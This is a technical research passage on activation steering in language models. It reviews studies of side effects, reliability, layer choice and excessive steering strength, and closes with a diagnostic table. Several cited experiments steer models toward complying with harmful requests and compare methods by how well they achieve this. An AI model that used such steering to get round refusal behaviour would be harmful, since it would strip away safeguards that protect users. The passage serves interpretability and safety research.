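Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured named side effects on a larger scale. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less, or to show less bias, and tested each steered model on 17 datasets. They call the unintended change entanglement and compute it as

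√(average squared change in score over the datasets outside the target).

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. The highest average entanglement was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models, while reasoning stayed below 2%.

| Steering target | Other behaviours that changed |
|---|---|
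| More compliance with harmful requests | Sycophancy and user retention got worse. Explicit bias and moral judgement got much worse in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen. |
| Less hallucination | Political answers moved left in Gemma and right in Llama. |
| Less bias | Hallucination rates changed unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. |

Test-set size may explain part of this pattern. Each social behaviour has only about 110 prompts. If steering flips 10% of the grades with no overall tendency, the score will typically change by about 3 points by chance, compared with about 1.5 points on the reasoning tests. Because the changes are squared, this noise counts as positive entanglement. This noise can't explain the largest effects, which reached 76% for social behaviours.

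Answer format can also create a false side effect. In the political test, 67% of answers from steered Llama models and 35% from Gemma were not valid options, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two options instead of reading the generated answers.

They tested five methods. DIM projects the mean difference out of the activations throughout the model. ACE does this at one layer and also restores the average component of the negative examples. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the mean difference. PCA adds the main axis of variation, and LAT adds the main axis of the differences between randomly paired activations. The table gives improvement on the target divided by entanglement. A negative value means the target behaviour moved the wrong way.

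| Target and model | DIM | ACE | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, Gemma | none | 5.96 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Harmful compliance, Llama | 6.50 | 7.72 | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| Harmful compliance, Qwen | 4.48 | 9.40 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | −0.66 | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 0.19 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 0.49 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
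| Bias, Gemma | 5.22 | 2.00 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Bias, Llama | 5.46 | 4.08 | 4.14 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Bias, Qwen | 6.76 | 2.09 | −0.05 | 5.18 | 8.70 |

The first three methods all use a mean difference, but their results for harmful compliance differ widely. The methods also differ in the operation, the layers and tokens they change, and the format of the training prompts, so the table can't show which direction is best. The direction may still matter. CAA and PCA gave similar improvements on one kind of hallucination in Llama, but PCA also reduced a second kind while CAA increased it.

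Siu and colleagues discarded any setting with a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. This filter rejected every DIM direction for harmful compliance in Gemma, which is why that value is missing. Without the filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target reduced entanglement again for harmful compliance and hallucination, but worked poorly for bias.

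### Comparing side effects with geometry

It would be useful to know whether covariances or cosines predict this pattern, but the published results can't answer that. Siu and colleagues report no covariances or cosines between behaviours, and entanglement discards the sign of each change. A proper comparison would need:

- the signed change in every behaviour, at a matched effect on the target
- the steering vector, with its layer and strength
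- a mean difference for every other behaviour at the same layer, to compute cosines
- texts with labels for several behaviours at once, to compute correlations between labels
- the gradient of each behaviour's score with respect to the activation, to estimate its readout

The gradients rⱼ matter most, because the linear model predicts that an edit δ has a side effect of rⱼᵀδ on behaviour j. Cosines and label correlations are only substitutes for them. The comparison should start with methods that add a vector, because projecting out a unit direction d changes a readout by −(dᵀh)(rⱼᵀd), which depends on the activation h and so varies from text to text.

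Label correlations alone can't explain the political results. Gemma and Llama learned to hallucinate less from the same texts, so any correlation between hallucination and politics in those texts was the same for both models, yet they moved in opposite directions politically.

Raj directly compared side effects with cosines for the seven behaviours. At seven depths in each of the four models, Raj steered towards each behaviour and measured the other six, for a total of 1,176 measurements. Every push was 20% as long as a typical activation. The rank correlation between the cosine of two mean differences and the signed side effect was 0.29, which is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation between their absolute values was only 0.04. The cosine was therefore a weak guide to a side effect's sign and almost no guide to its size.

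Some mismatch between cosine and leakage is unavoidable because a cosine is always symmetric and leakage need not be. Side effects also varied with depth, averaging about 0.036 a little before the middle of the models and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths.

### Examples that disagree

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines this for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. It measures reliability by the share of questions on which steering makes the wanted answer less likely relative to the alternative. Steering was more reliable when the differences Δᵢ pointed in similar directions and when the two classes were well separated along Δμ. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave different directions but similar performance,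 so rewording them is unlikely to fix an unreliable vector.

The average pairwise cosine c between the Δᵢ measures how well the examples agree. If the Δᵢ have equal lengths, their average cosine with Δμ is about √c. For c = 0.04 this is 0.2, so only about 4% of a typical difference's squared length lies along the steering vector. A low c can come from random variation between examples, which averages out and may be harmless, or from a concept that shifts the activation differently in different contexts, which leaves no single pattern to add. Computing Δμ separately for each topic helps to distinguish the two, because in the second case the directions will continue to disagree as the number of examples grows.

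### Concepts that the output doesn't use

A probe can detect a concept at a layer where steering has no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa trained a linear probe that was over 93% accurate at every layer, but adding the mean difference at early layers didn't change the probability of the target token.

Billa proposes a check that uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final-layer token readouts directly to an earlier layer's activations. The check measures accuracy as how often the correct token ranks first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Billa suggests that steering with the mean difference will have a negligible effect if accuracy stays below 5% at every layer, and will probably work if accuracy exceeds 10% at any layer.

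These correlations partly reflect concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 or higher in three others. The check also suits one-token answers and ignores what later layers do to the activation, but Sadeghi and Becker successfully steered truthfulness and sentiment from slightly before the middle of their models.

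Gangloff's experiments account for the later layers by carrying the final-layer readout of a concept's name back to the steering layer. They then compare this estimate with the concept's mean difference. For mathematical concepts in the 7-billion-parameter model, the cosines ranged from −0.06 to 0.11, with a median of 0.02, about what two unrelated directions would give. For emotions, the average cosine was 0.06 in this model and 0.09 in one with 32 billion parameters. These small differences in cosine mattered. In the larger model, adding an emotion's mean difference typically put its name among the 20 to 40 tokens whose probability rose most. For mathematical concepts without a common-word name, the name typically ranked 16,000th or worse.

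### Similar differences, different outcomes

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, tested whether prompts respond similarly to steering when adding an instruction that asks for a concept changes their activations in similar ways. For each prompt, they subtracted the activation without the instruction from the activation with it, and recorded the steering strength at which the concept first appeared in the output. In Gemma-2B, the similarity between two prompts' activation differences had a correlation of −0.034 with the gap between their steering strengths, which is indistinguishable from zero.

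They explain that when there are more concepts than coordinates, different combinations of concepts can produce the same difference, so we can't identify the combination from the difference alone. In the two-feature example, the half-difference m = (1.3, 0.4) equals a₁ + 0.5a₂, which includes half a unit of formality. If there were a third feature with the pattern (0, 1), m could also be 1.3 units of truthfulness plus 0.4 units of that feature, with no formality.

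This ambiguity matters less if the readouts are known, because the linear model predicts a change of rᵀδ whatever combination produced δ. The experiment may also have a simpler explanation, which is that some prompts start closer to expressing the concept and so need a weaker push, even if their differences point the same way. Gao and colleagues measured the target concept and text coherence, not named side effects, so applying their result to leakage is an extrapolation.

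### Too strong a push

The linear model fails for any direction if the push is strong enough. Gangloff expressed strength as a fraction of the typical activation length. On texts about a related concept, steering had a consistent effect only between 0.15 and 0.55 in the larger model, and between 0.36 and 0.55 in the smaller one when adding the vector. At strengths of 1.3 and above, subtracting a concept raised its measured score by 28 to 209 standard deviations instead of lowering it. The scores of other concepts also rose, and the text was incoherent.

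Steering in both directions is a simple test for this kind of failure. Let s₀ be the score without steering, s₊ the score after adding the vector and s₋ the score after subtracting it. The response then has two parts:

odd part = (s₊ − s₋)/2 and even part = (s₊ + s₋)/2 − s₀.

With equal strengths, a linear response has no even part. The table applies this to Raj's tests of free-form answers, which a language model scored from 0 to 4.

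| Behaviour | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

Sycophancy responded mostly as intended. For hallucination, pushing in either direction raised the score by the same amount, which suggests general disruption. Raj chose the two strengths separately, so the even parts for sycophancy and refusal are only approximate. The hallucination result doesn't depend on this, because opposite pushes can't both raise a linear score. These settings had stayed within the 3-point ability budget and worked on multiple-choice questions, so a researcher should repeat the test on the kind of output users will see.

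### Telling the causes apart

The best first step is to reduce the strength, because too strong a push can produce the same symptoms as every other failure. The second step is to check that the direction is stable, since an unstable one can't provide evidence about the model's readouts. The third is to balance the training texts. If a side effect persists with a small push, a stable direction and balanced texts, the assumed readouts are the most likely cause.

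| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction reads the concept well but steers weakly | Wrong direction: a filter in place of a pattern | Compare it with Δμ at equal KL | Use Δμ, or choose λ by its steering effect |
| A named feature changes in the direction of its correlation with the target | Confounded data | Compare the feature's average in the two groups of texts, then recompute Δμ with balanced weights | Balance the texts or use joint regression |
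| The whitened direction differs between random halves of the data, while Δμ is stable | Poor covariance estimate | Compare the predicted variance of the score with its variance on held-out texts | Add diagonal loading or collect more independent texts |
| A side effect persists or reverses after balancing | Wrong readout assumption | Make small pushes along several directions and measure every named feature | Constrain the push with the measured responses |
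| Probes succeed but every direction fails to steer | No usable readout at that layer | Try other layers, and use the logit lens for one-token answers | Change the layer, or use prompting or fine-tuning |
| The average effect is good but many prompts move the wrong way | No single pattern for the concept | Compute the cosines between example differences, within and across topics | Split the concept into narrower ones |
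| Adding and subtracting the vector have the same effect, or the text becomes incoherent | Excessive strength | Halve the push and see whether the effect halves | Use a weaker push or steer fewer tokens |
| Random directions at equal KL work as well | General disruption | Repeat with more random directions and new prompts | Reject the direction |
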